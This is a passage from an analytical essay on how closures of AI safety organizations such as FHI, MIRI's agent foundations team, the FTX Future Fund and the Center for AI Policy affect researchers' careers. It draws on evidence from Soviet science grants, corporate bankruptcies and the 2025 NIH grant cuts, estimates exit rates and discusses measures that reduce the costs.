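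The financier George Soros set up a foundation to help them. In 1993 it gave $500 each to more than 26,000 scientists, which was about a year's salary at the time. Anyone with three publications in approved journals since 1988 could get the money by certifying a few things, including that they intended to spend most of the year on research. The foundation paid out within four months of announcing the programme and didn't check what people did afterwards.

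The simple rule made it possible to measure what the money achieved. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) gives the example of two physicists of about the same age in Moscow, each with three publications. One qualified, having published once in 1988 and twice in 1992. The other did not, because their first article came out in 1987, a year too early. Two such people are likely to be similar in most other ways, so a difference in their later careers probably comes from the grant. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design, because it tests for a jump in outcomes at a cutoff.

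Not everyone who qualified applied, and some people who seemed not to qualify had received a grant. The original applications no longer exist, so Ganguli had to reconstruct eligibility from a publication database. The calculation allows for these mismatches by dividing the jump in the outcome at the cutoff by the jump in the share of people with a grant. For example, the share with a grant might rise from 10 to 50 percent just past the cutoff, while the share who stay in science rises by 8 percentage points. The estimated effect on someone who received a grant because of the cutoff would then be 8 divided by 0.4, or 20 points.

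The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and kept some in science who would otherwise have left. *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), the later version of the study, reports that these effects were long-lasting. The study treated scientists as staying in science if they published at least once in the period afterwards, so those who carried on without publishing counted as having left. By that measure, MIRI's researchers would have appeared to leave the field during the years MIRI kept their work private.

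The grant's effect on staying in science was strongest in poorer areas outside Moscow. Moscow had higher wages and more jobs outside science, so $500 was less likely to keep a scientist in science there. In Moscow the grant reduced emigration instead, perhaps because leaving the country was easier from there.

The split between Moscow and the provinces is the most useful part of the study for AI safety. A machine learning engineer in San Francisco is in a much more extreme version of the Moscow scientists' position, and a few months' salary won't match an offer from an AI company. A mathematician who works on agent foundations has fewer outside offers for that knowledge, so a bridge grant, which supports someone between sources of income, could make more difference to the mathematician.

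A strong sense of mission complicates this. In Ganguli's model, a scientist stays if the pay, working conditions and personal satisfaction of science together outweigh those of the best job outside it. A grant changes the decision only for people who find the two options nearly equal. Abram Demski carried on with his research after MIRI stopped paying him and before he had any grant, so money in those months might have made his life easier without affecting whether he stayed. The choice may be much closer for someone who cares about AI risk but has a family to support and no savings.

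Supporting AI safety researchers would cost far more per person than supporting Soviet scientists did. The individual grants totaled about $13 million, which would support about 87 AI safety researchers for a year at $150,000 each. Soviet salaries had fallen so low that a foreign donor could keep thousands of trained people at work for little money. Ganguli also stresses that grants achieve most where there is little other funding. AI safety has several other funders, but a researcher whom all of them have turned down may be in much the same position as a Soviet scientist without a grant.

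Soros's foundation also gave about 2,000 leading scientists a further $1,000 each to divide among their collaborators. These grants raised the leaders' own output, but they also seem to have made it easier for the leaders to emigrate later, possibly because continuing to publish kept them attractive to employers abroad. A grant that keeps a safety researcher productive could likewise help that person get hired by an AI company later.

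### When companies fail or close their laboratories

Corporate inventors are in some ways a better comparison for AI safety staff, because their employers can disappear completely. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye (2024) followed US inventors at 951 firms that went bankrupt between 1980 and 2015. They included every inventor who had been at a firm in any of the three years before it filed for bankruptcy, which avoids counting only those who stayed to the last day.

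Inventors' productivity was on average 3 to 4 percent lower in the ten years after a bankruptcy than in the ten years before, and it fell most in the first three years. This small average decline leaves out people who gave up inventing, because the study treats an inventor's career as ending with the last patent.

The losses were larger for inventors who depended on colleagues. Those who had written all their patents with others at the same firm had a 6 percent larger fall in patents, and a 10 percent larger fall in citations per patent, than those who had written none with them. They were also 12 percentage points less likely to still be patenting two years later. Baghai and colleagues describe this as 18 percent below the average inventor's chance, which implies that about two thirds of the affected inventors were still patenting then.

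The team inventors had been more productive than the others before the bankruptcy, and the pattern also held among the top tenth of inventors, so the result probably isn't due to weak inventors who had relied on talented colleagues. The team inventors seem to have lost the knowledge of how to work with particular people, which is hard to write down or to use with anyone else.

Inventors lost less when they moved to a new employer with past collaborators. They were less likely to do so where courts enforced non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a rival. California, where OpenAI is based, doesn't enforce most of these clauses, so they are less of an obstacle for AI companies there. Lack of money is a bigger obstacle for nonprofits. Keeping a group together, as the AI governance team did when it left Oxford, requires a funder or new employer to pay several salaries at once.

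Many of these firms didn't close. Of the 526 whose fate Baghai and colleagues could establish, 178 went into liquidation, 221 emerged as independent companies and others bought the remaining 127. Team inventors did worst after liquidation and better if another industrial company bought their firm.

Scientists who keep their jobs after their company is acquired can still become less productive. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (2022) studied 15,318 inventors in 1,375 acquisitions between 1990 and 2010. It found that retention fell by 13.5 percent and productivity, measured by patents and their citations, fell by 35 percent. Productivity fell more among those who stayed, especially if their expertise was closely tied to the acquired company.

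These results suggest that OpenAI's reassigned safety researchers may have lost a good deal even though they kept their jobs. A specialist in controlling superintelligent systems may have as much trouble on another team as a biotech inventor whose company's new owner wants different drugs. Patents are a poor measure of safety research, though, and a reassigned researcher might do useful product work that never appears in a paper.

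The chance of finding new work also varies by region. *When they leave declining firms, highly skilled high-tech workers are also more likely to leave struggling American regions* (Haller, 2022) used patents to follow inventors from 110 US firms that had closed, gone bankrupt, merged or been bought. In some regions as many as 70 percent found another job in which they patented, and in others as few as 20 percent did. Productive and well-connected inventors found new work more easily, while those with narrow skills had more difficulty. The sample includes people who left voluntarily, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of losing a job.

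Contacts probably help because former colleagues already know whom to hire. Serafinelli and coauthors found that when a site closed, firms whose inventors had connections to the displaced inventors hired more of them and then became more innovative. AI safety is small enough that many employers will know an established researcher by reputation, but someone who joined six months before a closure may know hardly anyone outside the organization.

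The drug company AstraZeneca published unusually detailed figures on what happened to its staff when it closed its research base at Loughborough in England. According to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca PLC’s Loughborough Workforce Find New Jobs*, about 380 of the 1,300 staff moved to the company's other sites, 650 found new jobs and 35 started businesses. Another 120 retired, retrained or took a career break, which leaves 115 unaccounted for.

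It is hard to tell from these figures how many people left research, because the 650 new jobs could all have been in other laboratories or all in unrelated trades. If the 120 count as having left and the 380 as having stayed, the exit rate could be anywhere between 9 and 71 percent. AstraZeneca had some information on 91 percent of its staff, but the range is almost as wide as for the Future of Humanity Institute because the figures don't show what work people did in their new jobs.

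Large companies can also give more warning than a nonprofit that depends on its next grant. AstraZeneca announced in March 2010 that it would close its research site in Lund, Sweden. Eurofound, the EU agency that records large job losses, gives the planned end date as December 2011, so staff had up to 22 months to look for work. The Center for AI Policy had enough money for little more than one month when it appealed to the public.

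### The American grant terminations of 2025

The largest recent shock to researchers' funding came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In early 2025 it unexpectedly terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It also froze another 1,534 grants partway through, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026). The terminations disproportionately affected women and early-career researchers.

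Junior scientists tend to rely on one grant, so losing it can leave them with no funding. R&D World's *Women early career scientists bore the brunt of 2025 NIH grant cuts* gives this as a reason why graduate students, postdocs and assistant professors are among the most vulnerable. This fits what Tham and colleagues found in laboratories with a single grant. Many newcomers to AI safety are in a similar position, as they may live on a grant for a few months of training and have no other funder.

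So far, much more is known about which grants ended than about what the researchers did next. A team at the University of California, San Diego, sent a questionnaire to 1,918 investigators with terminated grants, and 941, slightly under half, replied. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* reports that the terminations disproportionately affected Black, Indigenous and other minority researchers. Investigators who had left science by then may have been harder to reach, and the team didn't send the questionnaire to staff whose salaries came from the grants.

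Surveys of smaller fields mostly measure how worried people are. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain* (2026), 68.6 percent of early-career astrobiologists said delayed or cancelled government funding was affecting their careers, and 89 percent expected some effect in the future. An "effect" could range from a late conference payment to unemployment. *Existential dread* (2026), a study of physics students and faculty, cites a *Nature* poll in which 75 percent of the US scientists who answered were considering leaving the country.

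Far fewer scientists will probably leave than the poll suggests. Late NIH grants led perhaps 1.5 percent of staff in affected laboratories to emigrate permanently, based on figures from Tham and colleagues. The 2025 cuts were far more severe than a late renewal, so their effect could well be larger. But people who answer a poll about leaving are likely to be those with the strongest feelings. The same caution applies to former AI safety staff who say they plan to stay in the field.

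Departures from the government itself are better documented. In 2025, 10,109 people with doctorates in science, engineering or health left federal jobs, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* reported in Genetic Literacy Project's *10,000 scientists gone* (2026). They made up 14 percent of the federal employees who had such doctorates at the end of 2024. At 14 research agencies, departures outnumbered new hires by eleven to one. The total combines dismissals, resignations and retirements, and it doesn't show how many of these people are still scientists.

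A large budget doesn't necessarily protect jobs either. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that the NIH has begun making fewer grants, each larger and covering more years. At one point in 2026 it had issued about 2,300 new grants, roughly half as many as a year earlier, even though its budget might look intact on paper. The same could happen in AI safety if donors gave more in total but concentrated it on a few large organizations. Someone who lost a job at a small nonprofit would then have fewer places to apply.

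## Do closures push people out of AI safety work?

Most of the people whose jobs after a closure are known still work on AI safety. Since 2020, 65 identifiable people have lost a post, or left one around the time their team broke up. Later jobs are known for 25 of them, of whom 20 are still in AI safety and five do related work. None of the 65 is known to have moved to unrelated work or stopped working, but 40 of them have no known later job.

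| Former employer | People | Same research programme | Other AI safety work | Related work | Unrelated work, or none | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 12 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FTX's Future Fund | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| AI Safety Support, Arkose, Center for AI Policy | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
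| OpenAI | 20 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| US AI Safety Institute and its successor | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 65 | 11 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 40 |

Owain Evans no longer counts as one of FHI's unknowns because *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists a research group, Truthful AI, under his name, and he had worked on the truthfulness of AI models at the institute. William MacAskill worked at both GPI and the Future Fund but appears only once, under the fund.

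The total of 65 does not accurately measure how many people closures displaced. It probably misses some, since FHI alone had around 40 staff at its peak and OpenAI has reassigned researchers without naming them. It also includes 20 people from OpenAI, most of whom resigned. Excluding OpenAI and the government institute leaves 42 people, most of whom better fit the strict definition of displacement. Sixteen of the 42 have a known later job, and 15 of those are still in AI safety. Of the nine people traced from OpenAI and the government institute, four went into related work, probably because AI companies are especially keen to hire people from these organizations.

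### Researchers, support staff and leaders

| Group | People | Traced | Still in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, and heads of safety teams and institutes | 45 | 22 | 18 |
| Support and advocacy staff | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Had founded or run an organization, team or programme | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 13 | 12 |
| Slow endings (FHI and MIRI) | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Sudden endings (Future Fund and Center for AI Policy) | 15 | 2 | 1 |

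About half of the researchers are traceable, but only three of the 20 support and advocacy staff are. This gap is weak evidence about who left AI safety work, because researchers publish papers under their own names, while an operations manager can work for years without appearing in a search result.

Four of the 12 traced leaders moved to related work, compared with one of the 13 others. All four came from OpenAI or the US government, so the difference may have more to do with where they worked than with their rank. Leaders were also easier to trace than other people, and the split by seniority is rough, because "everyone else" includes several well-known philosophers and hardly anyone in a first job.

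People appear to fare far better after slow endings than sudden ones, but the two groups did different work. The slow group was almost all philosophers, mathematicians and other researchers, while the sudden group was almost all grantmakers, lobbyists and organizers. Only a comparison of people in the same occupation could show whether more notice helps them stay.

### What the untraced people could change

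Well-known people are the easiest to trace because journalists ask about them. Ough ends his history of FHI by describing what Bostrom, Ord, Sandberg, Drexler and Armstrong are doing now. He also quotes his interviews with Lewis Hammond and Tanya Singh but doesn't mention their current jobs. Institutions also report selectively. The Global Priorities Institute's closing page lists the universities that took its 14 economics graduates, but not where any of its researchers went.

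Searches for former safety researchers are also likely to miss those who left the field, because people check safety papers, the staff pages of safety organizations and forum posts. Someone who now designs software for hospitals won't appear in any of these. This may be the main reason no exits are known among the 25. The count also excludes the one clearly documented exit near these closures, that of the Center for AI Policy's communications director, because he resigned.

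LinkedIn would help trace these 65 people, but out-of-date profiles would matter more than they do in larger counts. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), for example, used LinkedIn résumés to estimate how many people at consulting firms can do machine learning research. People who leave a field have little reason to keep their contacts in it informed, but people who stay can also neglect their profiles, as two GPI researchers did, so an old job title isn't good evidence that someone has left.

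People who can't be traced can make a large difference to the estimated share who stayed in AI safety. Suppose closures displace 40 people, 30 of them can be traced, and 27 of those stayed in the field. That is 90 percent of the people traced. The rate for all 40 could be anywhere from 67.5 percent (27 of 40), if all ten untraced people left, to 92.5 percent (37 of 40), if all ten stayed.

That range is 25 points wide because a quarter of the people are untraced, and its width doesn't depend on how many of the traced people stayed. Tracing five more people would cut the range to 12.5 points. If *x* is the share of untraced people who stayed, the true rate is 67.5 percent plus 25 percent times *x*, or 80 percent if half of them stayed. Reporting 90 percent assumes that untraced people are just as likely to have stayed as traced ones, which the biases above make doubtful.

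The real count is much less complete, since 40 of the 65 people are untraced. If related work counts as leaving, between 31 and 92 percent of the 65 are still in AI safety, depending on how many of the untraced people stayed. The share is 62 percent if half of them stayed and 46 percent if a quarter did.

Twenty-two of the untraced people are researchers or senior safety staff from MIRI, OpenAI and the two Oxford institutes. Many of them have published, and they probably stayed in the field at about the same rate as the colleagues who have been traced. It is harder to guess how many of the 17 support and advocacy staff stayed, but many could easily find work elsewhere. If closures have driven many people out, most of them are probably in this second group.

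### People who would have moved on anyway

Even a complete count would overstate the effect of closures, because people also leave organizations that are doing well. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* is a rare record of such departures. It covers the first ten people to leave FHI's two-year scheme for young researchers, whose terms ended on schedule.

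Three of the ten took posts at FHI: one in its AI safety team, one co-leading its biotechnology team and one managing the scheme. A fourth joined a technology policy think tank, and a fifth took a postdoctoral post in AI ethics. A sixth had an offer to start a doctorate on autonomous machines, and a seventh had a $200,000 grant to run an institute on quantifying uncertainty. An eighth was about to start a master's degree in economics, and the other two didn't want to make their plans public. If the economics degree counts as an exit, between one and three of the ten left, depending on what those two did, even though nothing had closed. Several of the others moved to work only loosely connected to AI safety.

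These were plans, and some may have fallen through, but they suggest how the hiring freeze could have hurt later scholars. Three in ten of the first group stayed on at FHI, which happens to match Sandberg's estimate of how often the institute extended a first contract. Under the freeze, a scholar who finished a year or two later could not count on a job there.

As another rough baseline, the training programme MATS reports that 80 percent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, the same share as among the 25 traced people. The groups are too different for a proper comparison, since most MATS alumni are early in their careers and many of the 25 were already famous. Still, it is evidently normal for a fifth of people to work outside AI safety even where no employer has closed.

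### Does a job at an AI company count?

All five people in related work went to companies that develop AI. Two others, Jan Leike and Andrea Vallone, are also at such a company, Anthropic, but they do alignment research and count as still in AI safety. Whether closures push people out of the field therefore depends partly on what one thinks of these companies.

A safety researcher who moves from a nonprofit to an AI company may do the same work with far more computing power and earlier access to new models. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours suggests such jobs in several of its career reviews because a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens inside these companies (*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 2024). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI account for 85 of the 620 technical posts in the 2025 field count. If moving to a safety team at one of these companies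 counts as leaving the field, those 85 posts should be excluded from the count too.

Critics reply that these companies mainly produce more capable models, so their safety staff help a dangerous business sell its products and make its plans look responsible. A company can also announce a safety team and then fail to support it. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* relays a Fortune report that the Superalignment team never received the 20 percent of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, writes that the people working on AI safety might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. At companies whose other staff mostly build more powerful models, a safety researcher may face pressure to help with that work.

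It is harder to argue that people who move to general AI development have stayed in the field, because most of them will spend their time building models. Defenders of such moves say that a person who cares about safety can influence colleagues, or gain experience and return to safety work later, and both are possible. Some critics of the companies consider jobs on teams that do real safety work acceptable, and object only to building models in the hope of having influence later.

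| What counts as leaving AI safety | Exits among the 25 traced | Traced exit rate | Possible exit rate among all 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unrelated work, or none | 0 | 0% | 0–62% |
| General AI development and other related work too | 5 | 20% | 8–69% |
| Any job at a company that builds advanced AI | 7 | 28% | 11–72% |

The middle answer is the most sensible for measuring what closures do, because it depends on a person's work and not on their employer's reputation. But it is imprecise, and the traced exit rate falls to 16 percent if Ilya Sutskever, a borderline case, counts as still being in AI safety. The middle answer also requires information that outsiders seldom have, since a job title such as "research scientist" could cover either kind of work.

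Whether people at AI companies count as being in the field would matter even more if the count included people whom companies reassigned, such as the seven Platformer counted on OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. If nobody at an AI company counts, adding the reassigned people would roughly double the number of exits, although by that definition they had already left AI safety before the team closed.

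### Did people stay because the field was hiring?

People may have stayed mainly because there were plenty of other jobs. The field added more than 200 full-time equivalents a year between 2022 and 2025. Thirty of the technical organizations in the 2025 count date from 2023 or later. Together they have about 240 posts, almost ten times the 25 lost at the three technical organizations listed as closed.

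Some insiders dispute the headcounts. A researcher at one Californian centre put its technical staff at 18, compared with ten in the count, and a researcher at a Cambridge centre thought only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics. But other evidence also points to rapid growth. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted AI safety papers at major machine learning and AI ethics conferences and found 34 in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. The number of papers grew much faster than the staff of safety organizations, so much of this research probably comes from universities and companies that don't describe themselves as AI safety organizations. Displaced researchers could find work there too.

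Funding grew as well. In *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected Open Phil to make well over $500 million in AI and biosecurity grants that year, at least 60 percent more than in 2024. Kairos, which supports university groups and helps new organizations start, received $50 million from Open Phil for two years. Kairos doubled in size in six months and advertised ten jobs in areas such as events and group support. Former staff of Arkose or AI Safety Support could reasonably have applied for some of them.

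The field's growth most helps displaced senior researchers, who are also the easiest to trace. Research fellowships in AI safety will produce an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. If the field is still adding 200 to 300 posts a year, that is around ten graduates for each new post, although people also leave existing posts and not every graduate wants one. Employers are short of senior researchers who can supervise these newcomers, so those who lose their jobs are in demand. Displaced junior researchers compete with thousands of others for a few hundred vacancies.

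MIRI's former team offers a small test of the growth explanation because its specialty, agent foundations, barely grew. The 2025 count lists three active groups in that specialty with eight people in total, compared with about 120 people in groups classed under interpretability. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wrote that the team's research still had no proper institutional home and that its members would probably keep applying for money separately. Two of the team's mathematicians, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, carried on with the research, though they should have switched subjects or left if vacancies were the main reason people stay. Their cases suggest that commitment to the research matters as well as the number of jobs, but they are only two people, both well known, and they had a sympathetic donor.

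The growth also came partly from people who left. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI, has about 40 people in the 2025 count, as many as FHI had at its peak. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has five and Evans's group has three. These organizations also create jobs for other people, including some who lose posts elsewhere.

Even so, the field's growth is probably a large part of the explanation. Closures have so far happened while budgets were rising and many new employers were appearing. The same closures could push out many more people if funding fell everywhere at once, as briefly seemed possible after FTX collapsed.

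### A better way to find out

A better study would start from old staff pages. The last website of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) links to Internet Archive copies of its earlier site. October 2019 would be a good starting date. Sandberg's history includes a floor plan from that month, when the offices were at their fullest and the hiring freeze had not begun. Comparing later copies of the staff page would show roughly when each person left, including those who left long before the closure.

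Staff pages contain mistakes (GPI's left out at least one researcher), so former colleagues should check the list. Archived pages can also correct assumptions about who left. A copy of MIRI's 2026 team page on Longterm Wiki still lists Eisenstat under research, which supports the suspicion that he never fully left.

The study should then check what each person is doing 12 and 24 months after their own last day, since a single early check can mislead. A check made when Demski wrote *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* would have missed the grants he raised the following year. Someone reassigned inside a company can appear settled after 12 months and be gone after 24. Whoever runs the study should email everyone, because a web search alone would reproduce the bias towards people who stayed. If someone doesn't reply, a former colleague can often say whether they are still in the field.

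For each person, the study should record the employer, the main task and the rough share of time spent on safety. Readers who disagree about whether jobs at AI companies count as safety work could then calculate the exit rate themselves. The people classifying the researchers should not know who came from a closed organization, in case they expect closures to do harm. Some people will want privacy, as two of FHI's first scholars did, so the study should publish totals and keep names confidential.

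It also needs a comparison group of people in similar jobs, at the same time, whose employers stayed open. Former FHI staff could be compared with people who worked at Cambridge's two similar centres in October 2019, matched by role, seniority and subject. Both groups would have faced the same growing job market. If 75 percent of the FHI group and 85 percent of the Cambridge group were still in AI safety after 24 months, the closure's estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, even though 25 percent of the FHI group had left.

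Small numbers would limit even this study. With 65 people in each group, the margin of error on that 10-point difference would be about 14 points, so the true effect could be zero. With 200 in each group it would be about 8 points, but these closures may not have displaced 200 people in total. An easier test would compare FHI's young researchers who finished before the freeze with those who finished during it, since both groups joined the same scheme for the same two-year terms. What became of the first ten is already on record, so someone would only need to trace the later ones.

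## What do closures cost people and research, and what reduces the cost?

Exit rates don't measure the harm closures do to people who stay in the field. Someone still in AI safety two years after a closure may have gone months without pay, dropped a project or lost the colleagues they worked with best. The evidence for these harms comes mostly from personal accounts, and people who had a bad time have more reason to write one.

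### What people went through

Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lived with uncertainty for years. Lewis Hammond told Ough that they were in a "weird limbo for ages". He probably knew the closure was coming, but he learned of it from an IT worker. Nick Bostrom found the closure a relief because he had expected the faculty to let the institute "bleed out".

The operations staff worked extreme hours. Ough reports that Tanya Singh sometimes worked 22-hour days during the hiring freeze. Bostrom, in a statement that Sandberg quotes, says she worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks on end. He was praising her and may have exaggerated. Neither account says she burned out or explains why she left in June 2022, though exhaustion is a reasonable guess.

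By contrast, JJ of AI Safety Support and the former MIRI contractor both described their distress plainly. Abram Demski also felt somewhat burned out, but he blamed years of secret research rather than the loss of his job.

People who lost grants from FTX's Future Fund had almost no warning. Korbinian Kettnaker started a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge in October 2022, expecting $158,000 from the fund. The money hadn't arrived when FTX went bankrupt on 11 November. According to *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, his college gave him until 31 January to find another way to pay his fees and living costs, about £45,000 a year. He found nothing, asked the college to hold his place for the rest of the academic year, and left the next day. His subject may not count as AI safety, but the fund's AI grantees faced the same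 problem.

Another grantee heard on 9 November that the fund had stopped paying. In *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency*, the grantee describes losing, within days, all funding for the next year of operations.

For people who had already received their money, the uncertainty lasted much longer. By April 2023 the lawyer Mark Felger had heard from about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand for repayment, and many planned to wait and see. A researcher could still wonder whether they would have to repay a grant until the estate's deadline passed in November 2024.

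Looking for money also takes time away from research, as Demski found when MIRI ended his team. He would have liked to have many small donors so that he didn't have to keep justifying his work in grant applications. A commenter on *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* pointed out that he would need hundreds of donors at his highest tier. That tier seems to have been $50 a month, so raising $150,000 a year would take 250 supporters.

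Foreign researchers may have even less time. In the United States, skilled workers on the usual employer-sponsored visas generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. This risk is probably common because the field recruits from many countries, though nobody seems to have published an account of losing a visa in one of these closures. A personal grant may not solve the problem, because a visa can require an employer as well as an income.

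### What research can lose when everyone finds work

A team that disappears without anyone losing a salary, as OpenAI's Mission Alignment team did, can still lose something that is hard to write down. One former FHI member, quoted by Sandberg, thought that the institute's "secret sauce" was its people and intellectual culture, and that a manager who copied its structure would not get the same results. This fits the finding that bankruptcies most harmed corporate inventors who had always worked with colleagues from the same firm.

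MIRI's agent foundations team is the best evidence that a scattered group can recover. Jeremy Gillen announces in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant are working together again, about two years after MIRI parted with them. The other two members of the new team are Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. This moves Garrabrant from "unknown" to "same research programme elsewhere" in the overall count, leaving 39 of the 65 people untraced.

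Their host, Resolution, is a nonprofit that aims to use AI to speed up alignment research. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus set it up in June 2026. Some of the earlier research has continued there, with one of the new team's projects building on Eisenstat's theory of condensation and another on Demski's work on trust.

The wind-down may have helped Demski's research, because he could publish more after leaving MIRI. He thinks secret research goes more slowly because nobody outside can correct it. But he warned in 2024 that his openness might depend on his next employer, and a researcher who needs a job quickly has little power to bargain for the right to publish.

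Demski and Eisenstat kept exchanging ideas during the break, but for two years newcomers had no team to join. Gillen plans to recruit more experienced researchers first, and interns and junior researchers later. If MIRI really had ten technical staff, most of them are not on the new team, and their private work may never be published.

The revival also needed an unusual amount of money. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on the nonprofit's hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. Few scattered teams can expect a new institution with such a large budget to hire them. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, so the mathematicians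 again depend heavily on one organization's opinion of their work.

Joining a new host can also mean accepting its priorities. Gillen worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable in general and so leave less time to make it safe. His best guess is that Resolution will avoid such research, but he stressed that by joining he was not endorsing everything else it does.

At least Resolution is independent of the AI companies. The field lost some of that independence in 2026 when the founder of QURI, a small nonprofit that makes software for estimation and forecasting, left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. The founder's reasons, given in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, include tight computing budgets and the possibility that advanced AI will arrive soon. The founder chose to leave and so doesn't count as displaced, and Google DeepMind may well be a better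 place to do the new work. But QURI now has no full-time staff and has stopped doing research.

People who leave an AI company may still not be free to speak about it. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, news broke a day after Jan Leike left that OpenAI had made departing employees sign lifelong agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the agreements after they became public. Someone bound by such an agreement could continue safety research elsewhere but couldn't publicly explain what had gone wrong with their old team.

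Unfinished work is most at risk when no one else is doing anything similar. The Center for AI Policy's model bill covered audits, hardware security, liability and emergency powers. In *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, the group's former researcher calls the end of its work on such bills one of the biggest losses from the closure. The researcher knew of no other advocacy group developing such ambitious legislation in 2025. Some of the group's influence outlasted it. Representative Bill Foster came to its demonstration of AI risks and later attended other AI safety events.

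Counts of displaced staff omit the people who lose training places, because they never had a post. FHI ran a two-year scheme for young researchers, a summer programme for undergraduates, and scholarships for Oxford doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. The Global Priorities Institute had a summer fellowship and a scheme for economics graduates. The field now has far more training places than it did in 2018, but many of the newer programmes last only a few months, which is a poor substitute for two paid years to find a research question.

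### Can an organization outlive its purpose?

Sandberg was sad to see FHI go but took comfort that it "did not live past its time". He writes that organizations can forget what they were for and keep using money and people that would do more good elsewhere. Toby Ord said in his eulogy for the institute at an Oxford pub that its offspring were doing well, and that perhaps nothing would replace FHI itself, but that this might be fine.

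FHI was unusually willing to give up research areas. Around 2010 it moved away from the ethics of human enhancement, then its best-established subject, because other questions seemed more important. It later handed its research on insurance risk to another Oxford institute. Sandberg compares FHI to a greenhouse that raises seedlings to be planted elsewhere.

But FHI's best-known successors began while it was still open, so they don't show that it had to close. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk started in 2012 with an FHI administrator as its founding executive director, and the Centre for the Governance of AI left FHI in 2021. FHI might have produced more organizations if it had survived, and Sandberg himself thinks it could have achieved far more than it did.

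His argument fits MIRI better. MIRI's leaders had lost faith in agent foundations, and the mathematicians now have an employer that wants their work. Even so, better jobs have to make up for the time people lose in moving to them. Suppose ten researchers each lose six months to a closure. Over the next five years they will do 45 person-years of research instead of 50, so they have to be 11 percent more productive in their new jobs to get as much done. Over two years they would do 15 person-years instead of 20 and would have to be 33 percent more productive. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years should therefore be especially reluctant to break up a team that works well.

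### Seven ways to reduce the cost

| Measure | Who pays | What it protects | A case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | The employer, which may lose staff sooner | Time to find work, finish papers and sort out visas | MIRI's team took part in months of talks about its future |
| Severance | The employer, from its reserves | Income during a job search | No known terms for the nonprofits that closed |
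| Final grants | The departing funder | Current projects and pending applicants | The Long-Term Future Fund set aside about $2.8 million |
| Bridge grants | Another funder | Income between posts | Open Philanthropy helped former FTX grantees |
| Fiscal sponsorship | Donors, often through a fee to the sponsor | A legal home, payroll and accounts | MIRI decided against it for its mathematicians |
| Spinning out early | The team's own donors | The team, its methods and its projects | FHI's governance team left Oxford, but the other staff stayed |
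| Handing over data and code | The closing organization | Tools, records and drafts | QURI has money to maintain its software for at least four years |

Early notice is the cheapest of these measures, but it works best when it includes an end date. MIRI announced the agent foundations team's departure only about two weeks ahead, after months of internal talks. A firm decision in January 2024, with an end date in June, would have given the researchers the same warning and more time to act on it. Directors have reason to wait, since staff may leave and donors may give up once they hear that an organization might close.

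Money spent trying to keep an organization open can't go to severance. When Green-Lowe appealed to the public, the Center for AI Policy had ten employees and $150,000 left. Closing at once could have given each employee at most $15,000, a little over a month's costs per person. Every week of fundraising reduced that amount. The appeal was still a reasonable gamble, but the staff stood to lose if it failed. A board could protect them by setting aside severance pay while it still has plenty of money.

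A funder can make final grants only if it closes while it still has money. The Long-Term Future Fund had about $3.7 million when it closed. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, about $2.8 million was for existing applicants and projects and $0.9 million for a new fund, and the managers didn't expect to lower their standards much to spend it. Lightcone Commons, which is to distribute much of the money, waived its fees, normally 5 percent. One commenter pointed out that many recipients were still likely to be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. That is hard to avoid in a small field, but it gives well-connected researchers a better chance of support when a funder closes.

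FTX's fund could not make final grants, so its grantees needed another funder. Open Philanthropy paused most of its new grants in this area in November 2022, but it promised to honour existing commitments and prevent harmful disruption to its core grantees. Everyone else had to apply. Open Philanthropy warned applicants that its standards were rising and that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them. Those without an urgent deadline could expect to wait about six weeks, or longer in doubtful cases.

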